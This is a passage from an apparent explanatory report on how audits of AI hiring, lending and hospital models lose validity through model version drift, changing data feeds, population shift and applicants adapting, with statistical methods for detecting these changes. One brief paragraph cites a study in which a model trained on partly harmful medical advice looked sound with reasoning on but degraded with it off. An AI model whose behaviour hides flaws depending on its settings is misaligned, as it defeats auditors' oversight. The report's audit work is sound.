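| Mistral | mistral-large-2411 | 0.23 (€24,084) | mistral-large-2512 | 0.51 (€19,691) |

The premium was positive in all 16 runs on the main pitch, including the October repeats and two runs of Anthropic's Claude. Its size was much less stable, and the two scales in the table can give different results. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the standard deviation, because the newer model's offers had a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000.

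Joint tests found a difference between the old and new model in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all the comparisons. In three of the pairs, the two models were tested a year apart. OpenAI's older model was still running, so Facchini could compare it with its successor on the same day. The older model's gap that day was €12,966, about half the successor's, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

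DeepSeek's bias toward founders from elite universities also shifted from how much money it gave to whom it funded. The old model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap between the two groups fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

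Because the sign is stable, Facchini proposes that regulators could audit a property across a whole class of models, since the finding would still hold after any one of them was replaced. This works for a claim about direction, so a fund could reasonably expect its next language model to favour elite founders too. It works less well for a hiring tool, where the decision may depend on whether an impact ratio is 0.95 or 0.75. Stability also has to be shown separately for each property, because the French premium at OpenAI disappeared without any change in the model's name.

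The choice of test material also matters. In October, Facchini gave six models six different pitches. The elite premium was statistically supported in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from gpt-5.6-sol. Within each of the other five models, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest, a wider range than the change in gpt-4.1 over a year. The pitches always ran in the same order, so changes during the run could explain some of the variation. Still, an auditor who rewrote the pitch between audits could easily mistake the effect of the wording for drift.

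### Notice periods and contracts

An employer could plan a new audit in time if providers always gave a year's notice of changes. Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models, as they stood on 29 October 2026. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

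| Company | Minimum notice for generally available models | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrawn from its shared service in May 2026 |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |

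None of the notice periods that providers state covers the full year for which a New York City employer can rely on a bias audit. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the provider gave half the promised notice. OpenAI's deprecations page confirms one of these cases, showing that the company gave three months' notice on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason in this case.

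A redirect can come sooner than a shutdown. According to the changelog for Google's Gemini API, the company released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October, eight weeks later. By mid-October, an audit of gemini-3.7-flash finished in September would no longer have described the model that users got when they requested that name. Google also offers names that it deliberately points at newer models, such as gemini-flash-latest, which changed models in January 2026 and again in May. Developers whose tools use such a name can't rely on one audit for a year, whatever its result.

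Fixed names offer more protection, within limits. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID. The promise doesn't cover the serving infrastructure, including safety classifiers and the logic that selects words, and Anthropic warns that updates to these can cause minor differences in behaviour. For example, according to Facchini, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights.

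None of the public contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model. Anthropic's 60 days' notice, for instance, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately, and an employer who plans to rely on an audit for a year has good reason to ask for them.

### Recording what the auditor measured

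The easiest safeguard is to keep a record that lets someone repeat the audit later. For each answer, it should include the model name in the request, the served-model string, the date, the settings, the full prompt, the raw answer and the rule that turned the answer into a decision or score.

Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the study's software had saved them all, and the files from 2025 and 2026 matched character for character. An auditor can confirm such a match without reading thousands of prompts by comparing the files' hashes, which are short codes calculated from their contents. The match needs to be exact because even an extra space or a different date format can change the text a model receives.

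Some providers return a code that identifies the system's current setup as well as the model name. OpenAI's guide to reproducible outputs describes one such code, the system fingerprint, which represents the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration. The fingerprint changes when the customer changes the request settings or when OpenAI updates its serving setup, which may happen a few times a year. A new fingerprint under the same settings is a reason to repeat the test, but it is not evidence that the audited behaviour has changed.

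An unchanged label doesn't prove unchanged behaviour either. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same served-model string in September and October 2026, yet its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88. The change remained statistically significant after correction, even with names as the independent units. Most of the October run also went much faster than its beginning, and the amounts became more variable. Facchini repeated the run only once, so can't say whether Claude had changed or whether its results normally vary this much.

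The audit record should include the model's settings because they can change how the same weights behave. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small downloadable model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An audit done with reasoning on would therefore be poor evidence of how a tool behaves after its operator turns reasoning off to save money.

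### Repeating a fixed test

An organisation can save a sample of cases from its audit and rerun them through the model at intervals. For a hiring tool, the sample might be 500 CVs with their original scores. Because the inputs are identical each time, a change in the scores reflects a change in the model rather than in the applicants. The organisation needs permission to keep and reuse the real cases, or it can write artificial ones that resemble them.

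The saved cases have to test the behaviour the audit measured. When users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's existing tests did not at first reproduce the problems. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to keep answers short had caused a 3% drop. Kaplan found that an overall score would not have shown the effect of the harmful training, because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour. An employer who relies on an impact ratio should therefore check selection rates by group as well as the tool's general accuracy.

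A much cheaper test can run in between. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several requests on each of two dates. It then shuffles the results between the dates many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. In experiments on altered models, the method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with a ranking accuracy of 0.92. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter service return the necessary probabilities. An alarm also doesn't show whether hiring decisions have changed, so it is best used to trigger the fuller test.

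Before comparing this month with last year, the tester needs to know how much two runs of the same model differ. Kaplan's null test compares two independent samples from one model, and the measured difference should be close to zero. In a similar check by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023, outputs from the same version differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to Kaplan. If 7% of saved CVs receive a different decision on an immediate repeat and 8% do a year later, the model may have changed very little.

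It makes sense to run the replicates in the same week as the main test, at different hours. One repeat is too few to estimate the variation between runs, as Facchini acknowledges. The order of the cases should also be random. In one September run of gpt-5.6-sol, the elite premium was 0.27 in the first half and 0.42 in the second. A tester who sent all the men's CVs in the morning and all the women's in the afternoon could mistake a change like that for a difference in how the model treats men and women.

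### Testing for equivalence

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To support the claim that a model is stable, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable change in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that margin, the test supports equivalence at the usual 5% level.

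Suppose an employer replays n saved CVs. Let b be the number that the tool selected last year and rejects now, and c the number it rejected last year and selects now. Then

change in selection rate = (c − b)/n, and SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

With 500 CVs, b = 25 and c = 15, the selection rate falls by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.26 points. The 90% interval runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.1. The drop is not statistically significant on an ordinary test. But if the employer had set a margin of 3 points, the data would not support equivalence either, and the employer would need more cases.

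With 3,000 CVs and the same proportions, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a fall of 1.2 points. The test now gives strong evidence both that the tool's decisions have changed and that the change is within the margin. The employer could keep relying on the old audit's selection rate, allowing for a difference of up to 3 points.

The right margin depends on how close the audit result was to a threshold. For a group with a 40% selection rate that needs 38.4% to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a fall of 3 points would reverse the result. The employer must also set the margin before seeing the new data, since almost any change can look acceptable afterwards. The replicates are there to measure anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as the change in Claude's October results, because the formula treats the CVs as independent and leaves such shifts out.

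Facchini's results for gpt-4.1 include every combination of the two tests. The table uses a margin of 0.20 in Cohen's d and treats each answer as independent.

| Effect | Change over the year (95% interval) | Change detected after correction | Equivalent within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female founder | +0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) | No | Yes |
| Elite university | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | Yes | Yes |
| Kurdish name | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.01) | No | Not shown |
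| French name | −0.30 (−0.42 to −0.19) | Yes | Not shown |

The Kurdish row is the one where an ordinary significance test would wrongly suggest stability. Five of the nine effects were equivalent within 0.20, and none were within 0.10. Facchini had not chosen either margin in advance, and the study was too small to establish equivalence within 0.10 for the comparisons between groups of names.

A better test would use more names, because sending each profile more often would help only up to a point. The independent units were the 36 names, and with that many, Facchini had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the elite premium only if it was at least 0.18. The observed fall was 0.10.

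If the results fall outside the margin, the old audit no longer supports using the tool, whether the cause is version drift or product drift. If the provider has announced a replacement but still serves the old model, the organisation can run both on the saved cases in the same week, much as OpenAI advises customers to do before switching. Once the provider has shut the old model down, the organisation can compare the new model's answers only with the saved ones.

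## Checking whether the data reach the model in the same form

An unchanged model can give different answers about the same people if information about them reaches it in a different form. Staff decide when and how to enter that information, and software then copies, converts and relabels it. These steps make up the data feed. Anyone who relies on an audit needs to check that both the model and the feed are still the ones the auditor measured.

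*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending. A credit model treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in the past two months as high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign. Every customer gains an enquiry, so the model now treats some of them as high risk, although none has become less likely to repay.

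*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists changes in coding systems, scanners, devices and workflows among those that can make a model less accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, left troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, out of their model's inputs, partly because the hospitals they studied used tests with no common scale. A hospital that changed its test, for example by installing new laboratory equipment, could create the same problem within its own records.

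### Records that change after the event

An auditor who wants a year of hospital records usually gets them from a data warehouse, a copy of the hospital's records organised for analysis. By then, staff have corrected entries and added late ones, sometimes dating them to when the event happened. The warehouse may therefore contain information the model did not have when it made its prediction.

In *EHR2Trace*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much back-dating diagnoses can affect a model's predictions. They predicted which of 131,007 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, would die by the day after discharge. In one version of the records, the model could use only what was available six hours after admission. In the other, the researchers moved every diagnosis from the stay back to the time of admission, as can happen when someone converts a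 table of diagnoses that has no times.

A model trained and tested on the back-dated records had a ranking accuracy of 0.965, so an auditor using those records would have judged it nearly perfect. The same model scored only 0.642 on the records as they stood at six hours, while a model trained on correctly timed records scored 0.829.

This is an extreme case, because the researchers back-dated every diagnosis. Ordinary recording delays did much less harm. When the researchers ignored only the gap between an event and its appearance in the records, such as the hours between taking a blood sample and filing the result, the model was within 0.012 of the correctly trained one. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with fields that staff complete at the end of a case.

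### An infection model in live use

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure how the data feed affects a model in live use. The team's model estimates each day how likely a patient at University of Michigan Health is to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They tested it on data-warehouse records from July 2019 to June 2020, then ran it on live data from July 2020 to June 2021. Clinicians never saw the live scores, so the model could not affect care.

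The infection model's ranking accuracy was 0.778 in the warehouse test and 0.767 in live use. Its Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.189. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none).

The two tests differed in both the year and the data feed. To separate these effects, the researchers extracted the same patients' records from the warehouse after the live year ended.

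| Period | Feed | Ranking accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same data feed, so the differences between them reflect the passage of time. Ranking accuracy rose by 0.005 and the Brier score worsened by 0.023. The last two rows cover the same patients, so the differences between them reflect the change in feed. Ranking accuracy fell by 0.016 and the Brier score worsened by 0.003.

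The feed therefore accounts for all of the drop in ranking accuracy but only about a tenth of the worsening in the Brier score. The paper's abstract attributes the performance gap mainly to the feed, which is true only of ranking accuracy.

Even the fall in ranking accuracy may be due to chance. Only 188 of the 26,864 live admissions led to an infection, and the 95% interval for the total fall of 0.011 runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The effect of the feed alone was not statistically significant either. However, the researchers resampled the live and warehouse versions independently. A paired comparison would probably have been more sensitive, because both versions covered the same patients.

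The Brier scores are also very high for such a rare outcome. Predicting a 0.7% risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. The researchers used each patient's highest daily risk score, which raises the Brier scores, but the risk scores are still better suited to ranking patients than to estimating their individual risk.

### What differed between the live and warehouse data

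Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and warehouse feeds at least once, but only 20% differed in more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version, using data from July to December 2020. Replacing patients' medication histories helped most, raising ranking accuracy from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing current medications raised it by 0.005, and replacing locations within the hospital raised it by 0.003. Replacing the vital signs made the model slightly worse.

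Some differences were mistakes that programmers could fix, such as the two feeds processing the hospital's location codes differently. Others came from the way hospitals work. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. The researchers replaced medication orders with records of the drugs patients had received, which change less.

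The live model failed to run on 10 of 356 days. In 46 admissions, the live and warehouse scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of these admissions included many days affected by failures.

An auditor should therefore use the scores a system produced at the time and the inputs behind them. Rerunning the Michigan model on warehouse records would have given a ranking accuracy of 0.783 for a year in which the model achieved 0.767.

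An operator can also repeat the comparison by saving the live inputs for a few hundred cases, extracting the same cases from the warehouse later and counting the fields that differ. Since the cases are the same, any difference must come from the feed. In Michigan, most warehouse updates came within 30 days of discharge, so waiting about a month would catch most of them.

### More recent live tests

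Hospitals call a test like Michigan's a silent trial, because the model runs on live data but nobody who treats patients sees its output. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A one-month trial in Michigan would have included only about 16 infections.

Several newer tests also found lower performance in live use. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its ranking accuracy fell from 0.65 in validation to 0.61 in a 13-month silent trial that ended in March 2023. The model's most predictive input was the reason for the appointment. Staff left this as "None Given" for 13–15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but the share later fell to 5–6%, possibly because staff became more careful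 about filling in the form.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent test of a system that detects side effects of cancer treatment. On 884 clinical notes from May to July 2025, the system performed worse than it had on older notes, which the researchers attribute to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of cases. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* found a small but statistically significant fall in ranking accuracy for a model that predicts death after surgery, though the live patients differed from those in the original study.

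These drops do not show how much the feed contributed, because the year and the patients also changed. The researchers would need a second extraction like Michigan's to measure the feed's effect.

### The change of diagnostic codes in October 2015

In October 2015, US healthcare providers switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has about five times as many diagnosis codes. Official tables convert old codes to new ones, but *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) reports that 27% of the diagnosis codes had convoluted matches and 3% had no match.

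Lee and colleagues used insurance claims from about 1.18 million Americans with coronary artery disease. They trained a model on patients up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke, then measured its ranking accuracy month by month. Accuracy declined gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015.

The researchers had already converted the old codes and kept only the first three characters of each, so unfamiliar codes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Clinicians also seem to have used the new codes differently, because some diagnoses became about twice as common after the switch. The study had no comparison group that kept the old codes, so other events in those months could have contributed, but the health of so many people is unlikely to have changed that abruptly.

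### The rise in sepsis alerts in early 2020

A sudden change in a model's output can also come from the patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

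Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. The rise in alerts depends on the weeks compared. It was 9% two weeks either side of the first case and 61% five weeks either side.

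Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to the cancellation of planned operations, which left sicker patients in the hospitals. They did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so the increase does not show that the model had become worse at detecting sepsis. But it created more work for staff, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

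*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It reports ranking accuracies from 0.82 to 0.92 for the model's second version and recommends that hospitals test the model locally. An audit at one hospital may be a poor guide to how the same model performs at another.

### The population stability index

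While waiting to see which borrowers default, many banks use the population stability index (PSI) to compare the current distribution of each input with an earlier one.

To calculate it, an analyst divides an input's values into k bins. If qⱼ is the share of cases in bin j in the earlier period and pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = (p₁ − q₁) × ln(p₁/q₁) + … + (pₖ − qₖ) × ln(pₖ/qₖ).

Suppose a lender had divided its customers into four equal groups by income, and the shares are now 10, 20, 30 and 40%.

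| Income group | Share then | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |

The PSI is 0.23. If the shares had not changed, it would be zero.

A PSI below 0.1 conventionally indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small or moderate change, and more than 0.25 a large one. The lender's result is moderate by this convention, but *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper cut-off at 0.2, which would make the same result significant.

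Neither cut-off has much support beyond habit. Yurdakul and Naranjo point out in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that practitioners use the cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that fixed cut-offs raise too many alarms in small samples and too few in large ones.

If the distribution hasn't changed and the earlier share of cases in each bin is known exactly, the population stability index (PSI) multiplied by the number of new cases approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of bins. With ten equal bins and 100 new cases, the PSI will exceed 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time. With 10,000 new cases, a PSI above about 0.002 is statistically significant at the 5% level, although a change that small may not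 matter.

A better approach is to ask separately whether chance could explain the population stability index (PSI) and whether the change is large enough to matter. For the first question, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that draws many samples, each the size of the current one, from the earlier distribution and calculates the PSI of each. The answer to the second depends on what the model does with the input, which the PSI does not measure.

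A rare category can have a large effect on the PSI. If a field was blank in 0.5% of records last year and is blank in 8% now, the blank category alone adds 0.21 to the index. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such bin can dominate the index and cause a false alarm, but here the alarm would be useful because it could reveal a broken form. If a category is new, such as a diagnostic code added this year, its earlier share is zero and the PSI is infinite. Merging it with another category gives a usable number but may hide an important change.

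The PSI also can't show whether the customers have changed or only the way their data are recorded. In the marketing campaign example, it would rise just as it would if the bank had started to attract people who apply for more credit.

### Whether a shift alarm predicts worse performance

Because the PSI is calculated from inputs or scores, it cannot detect an outcome shift that leaves them unchanged, so a model can lose its calibration while its inputs look steady. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this with loan data. The researchers altered borrowers' incomes, debts and use of credit, and in a second version they also reversed some of the default records. The PSI was the same in both. When they changed only the outcomes, it stayed at its baseline. For the model's scores in 2013, that baseline was already 1.03, about four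 times the usual cut-off, so the PSI would have triggered an alert before they changed anything.

The opposite error, mistaking a harmless change in the inputs for a failing model, is also common. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that monitors based on input shift tend to raise false alarms when the shift is harmless. In Michigan, 116 of the model's inputs differed significantly between the two years of warehouse records, yet its ranking accuracy rose slightly. *CredWise* (2026) reports that the PSI for borrowers' use of revolving credit rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, but does not treat this as evidence that the model had deteriorated.

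Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether input shift tracks performance, in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*. They divided 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions by year, from 2008 to 2019, trained a model on each year to predict deaths in hospital, and tested every model on every year. They then sorted the years into two groups by how similar their inputs were, using a measure of shift other than the PSI, and again by how well the models performed on them.

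The two groupings nearly matched. The inputs changed between 2014 and 2015, and the share of deaths that the models caught, one measure of performance, changed between 2013 and 2014. Most tests of association gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03. Models generally did best on years from their own side of the break, which the researchers attribute mainly to the new diagnostic codes. The break remained even after they grouped the old and new codes into common chapters.

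The p-values make this evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other and the study contains essentially one break. If two unrelated 12-year series each had a single break at a random point, the breaks would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The admission dates are also uncertain by up to a year, because the database disguises them to protect patients, although the main conclusions held when the researchers used three-year groups instead. The study supports the claim that one large change in coding affected both the data and the models, but it does not establish how often a smaller shift would be followed by worse performance.

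If input shift were the main cause of a model's poor performance, making the new inputs resemble the old ones should restore its performance. Wang and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts deaths among sepsis patients with heart damage. They trained it on MIMIC-IV and evaluated it on an older database from the same Boston hospital and on records from a hospital in Nanjing. Aligning the inputs lowered the PSI for most variables, but ranking accuracy fell by 0.003 to 0.023. The Brier score improved, by as much as 0.035 in Nanjing. The study compared sets of patients rather than periods, but it shows that a lower PSI does not guarantee better ranking.

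Lee and colleagues had only slightly more success. They retrained their models, giving more weight to patient records from before the code change that resembled those from after it. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms, improved by 0.002 to 0.020.

A PSI alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but operators should not extend an audit just because there has been no alarm. The speed of the change can help identify the cause. At the hospital with the MRI model, prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments to nearly 10% over several years, which looks like a change in demand. If an input changes overnight, the operator should first check whether anyone has altered a form, a code list, a device or the software that connects them. Comparing saved live inputs with a fresh extraction can then help locate the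 fault, but the operator needs cases with known outcomes to tell whether the model's predictions have become worse.

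## Checking whether the applicants have changed

An audit result can change because different people apply, even if the model and its data feed stay the same. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% of applicants for engineering jobs, whatever their sex. Last year, women and men each split their applications evenly between the two kinds of job. This year, 30% of the women applied for warehouse jobs and 70% for engineering jobs, while the men's applications stayed evenly split.

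| Group | Warehouse (selected / applied) | Engineering (selected / applied) | Overall selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, both years | 300 / 500 | 100 / 500 | 40% |
| Women, last year | 300 / 500 | 100 / 500 | 40% |
| Women, this year | 180 / 300 | 140 / 700 | 32% |

The women's impact ratio has fallen from 1.00 to 0.80, the limit under the four-fifths rule, although the tool still treats women and men alike in each job.

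A change in the mix can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the tool starts selecting 48% of the women who apply for warehouse jobs and 16% of those who apply for engineering, so that the ratio within each job is 0.80. If three-quarters of the women now apply for warehouse jobs, their overall selection rate is still 40% and the overall ratio is still 1.00.

To detect either problem, an auditor needs the counts for each kind of job, which audits under Local Law 144 need not include.

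### Reweighting last year's records

An employer who knows this year's mix can estimate what last year's audit would have found with it. The method is to give each of last year's records a weight:

w = (this year's share of that kind of applicant within the group) / (last year's share).

If s is 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one, the group's reweighted selection rate is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

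In the example, each woman who applied for a warehouse job last year has a weight of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, and each woman who applied for an engineering job has a weight of 1.4. The 300 women selected for warehouse jobs count as 180 and the 100 selected for engineering count as 140, which gives 320 out of 1,000, or 32%.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because some records count more than others. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. For the women it is 1,000² / 1,160, or 862. Using that number in the formula for the chance error of a ratio gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.91 around the forecast of 0.80.

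A larger change would shrink the effective sample size much more. If engineering had attracted 5% of the women last year and 95% this year, it would be only 55, because the forecast would depend almost entirely on last year's 50 women engineers.

Someone who has only the audit's totals can still put a limit on the effect of a changed mix. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that the gap between two groups' selection rates can grow by at most the sum, over both groups, of

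√[p(1 − p) × variance of w],

where p is the group's old selection rate. For the women, p is 0.40 and the variance of the weights is 0.16, so the limit is about 20 percentage points. The men's mix did not change, so they add nothing. The actual gap grew by 8 points, which shows how loose the limit can be.

Selection rates don't depend on later outcomes, so an employer can recalculate them once enough new applications have arrived. Reweighting is most useful before then, when the employer knows which jobs it will advertise, and afterwards, to explain a change. If the new ratio in the example were 0.70, the mix would account for the fall to 0.80, and the employer would still have to explain the further fall to 0.70.

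Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, used population weights in a similar way. They kept the census records, predictions and model updates fixed and changed only the weights. The apparent effect of the updates on the gap between groups depended on which population the weights represented.

With dozens of kinds of applicant, it can be hard to see which changed the result. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a method for dividing a change in a model's average prediction among subgroups. The researchers tested it on 250 shifts between census populations from different states and years.

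### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't help with a kind of applicant absent from the audit period, because last year's share is zero and the weight is undefined. Suppose the employer starts hiring delivery drivers as well, and one in five female applicants applies for that job. If the old records predict a 32% selection rate for the other four-fifths, the overall rate for women could be anywhere from 25.6% (if the tool rejects every driver) to 45.6% (if it selects them all). If the rate for men is 40%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be between 0.64 and 1.14. The employer needs to test the tool on real or realistic driver applications before relying on it for that job.

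The weights also correct only for the characteristics the employer used to define them. If more of this year's engineering applicants are new graduates, and the tool selects new graduates less often, weights based only on the job won't correct for the change. Dividing applicants into finer categories helps, but leaves fewer old records in each one.

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tested weighting methods by using one state's census records to estimate the share of people in another state who earn more than $50,000. Two established estimators made large errors for some target states, including Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. This may be partly because people with the same recorded characteristics earn different amounts in different states. A selection rate is easier to forecast, because an unchanged tool will usually give the same answer to the same application.

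### Fairness measures from one year to the next

The clearest year-to-year tests of fairness measures use US census data. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained a model on nationwide data from 2014 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then tested it on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy slipped slightly, but the gap between the shares of White and Black people predicted to earn that much stayed almost constant. This gap is comparable to a gap in selection rates. Versions of the model adjusted to close the gap in 2014 kept it closed through 2018.

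The stability probably came from the population, so it supports a no-change forecast less than it seems to. *Fairness Transferability* measured how much each variable in the census data shifted between 2014 and 2018. The share of people earning more than $50,000 shifted much more than any of the model's inputs. A fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so its gap could stay the same while its accuracy fell.

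The inputs differed more between states than the outcome did, and race differed most. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in others, accuracy and the gap could each rise or fall. An employer's applicants may change as much in a year as census populations differ between states, for instance if the employer opens an office in a new city or advertises on a different website.

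Later work also supports distinguishing between changes over time and differences between places. *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations* (2024) used one year's census data to learn how a model's settings affect its fairness, then predicted fairness in another year. With sex as the protected characteristic and data one year apart, the best combinations scored at least 97% on the paper's performance measure. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models in California and tested them in 11 states where 68% to 95% of residents were White. Two standard methods of correcting unfairness exceeded the permitted gap in all 11 states.

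Fairness can also change while the model stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studies property valuations, which stay fixed between reassessments while prices rise faster in some parts of the market than in others. An auditor could use these price movements to predict which properties will become more overvalued relative to others.

Small employers have another problem when they track the size of a gap from year to year. Ceross and Zhu give an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, where the true rate is 50% in both. Chance alone produces a measured gap of about 2 percentage points on average, because a gap in either direction counts as positive. Averaging ten periods doesn't remove this bias. It is negligible in the census data, which cover more than a million people a year.

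### Applicants who adapt

The examples so far involve changes in who applies. The same people can also change how they apply, especially if they learn what a screening tool rewards.

*Fairness Transferability* includes a simple model of this. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tool selects everyone above a cut-off. Applicants less than m below the cut-off try to raise their scores, and those nearest to it are most likely to succeed. On average, half of those who try succeed, so the group's selection rate rises by m/2.

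With a cut-off of 0.6, 40% of each group would pass if nobody adapted. If m is 0.2 for men and 0.1 for women, perhaps because more men can pay for coaching, 50% of men and 45% of women will pass, and the impact ratio will fall from 1.00 to 0.90. The higher scores may come from real improvement, such as a new qualification, or only from better presentation.

Generative AI has made it much easier for applicants to present themselves well, and the number of applications has grown. According to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), the software company Workday reported a median of 69 applicants per filled job in October 2026, up from 58 a year earlier. The increase was 40% in technology and media, and 84% of job seekers told Workday that they had used AI tools in their search. Past the Bots sells résumé checks, so it has a commercial interest in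 the problem.

LinkedIn's figures also show growth. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites the company's report of a 45% rise in applications over a year. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) gives the increase since before the pandemic. These figures measure different things, and none of them shows how much of the growth AI caused. A weaker job market would also lead people to apply for more jobs.

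If an employer interviews the same number of people while applications rise by 19%, as they did in Workday's figures, a selection rate of 48% will fall to about 40%. The impact ratio will stay the same only if applications from every group grow at the same rate.

### The lost value of tailored cover letters

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures how AI changed the information in written applications. It covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application included a price and a short proposal, which served as a cover letter. The researchers had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18.

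They compared applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For the last three rows of the table, the later figures come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

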